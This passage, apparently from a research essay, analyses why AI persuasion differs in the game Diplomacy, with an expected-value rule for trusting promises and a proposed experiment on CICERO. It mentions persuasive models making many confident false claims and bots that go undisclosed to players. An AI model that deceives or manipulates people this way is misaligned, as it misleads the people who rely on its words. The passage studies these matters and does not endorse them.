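Most of these trials leave out the conflict of interest that makes Diplomacy difficult. Suppose England asks Germany to move to Sweden and promises support. The move would gain Germany 3 percentage points of the final score if England keeps its word, and cost 6 if England doesn't. If *t* is the chance that England is sincere, Germany should agree only when

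3*t* > 6(1 − *t*), or *t* > 2/3.

A good argument can help by showing Germany that the move is worth more than it thought. If the gain is 5 points, Germany needs to be only 55% sure that England is sincere. But if Germany sees only a 30% chance of that, even an excellent argument for Sweden will fail. Participants in the policy experiments didn't have to weigh the risk of a broken promise, because their partner had promised them nothing.

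Participants also had little chance to check whether their partner was truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that it had lied. Diplomacy players are also poor at spotting lies from words alone, but within minutes they see whether the promised support arrived. A model that persuades people with many confident claims might do well in the first game year, 1901, but lose all credibility by 1903.

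The fairest comparison would keep CICERO's planner and replace only its language model with a newer one. Each game would have one bot and six people, and the researchers would tell players about the bot in half of the games. If people then followed the bot's suggestions as often as one another's, CICERO's poor persuasion was mainly due to its 2022 language model. If they did so only in the games where they hadn't been told about the bot, distrust would be the better explanation. If the newer model persuaded people early on but not in later game years, the likely cause would be a planner that assigns no value to keeping an ally.
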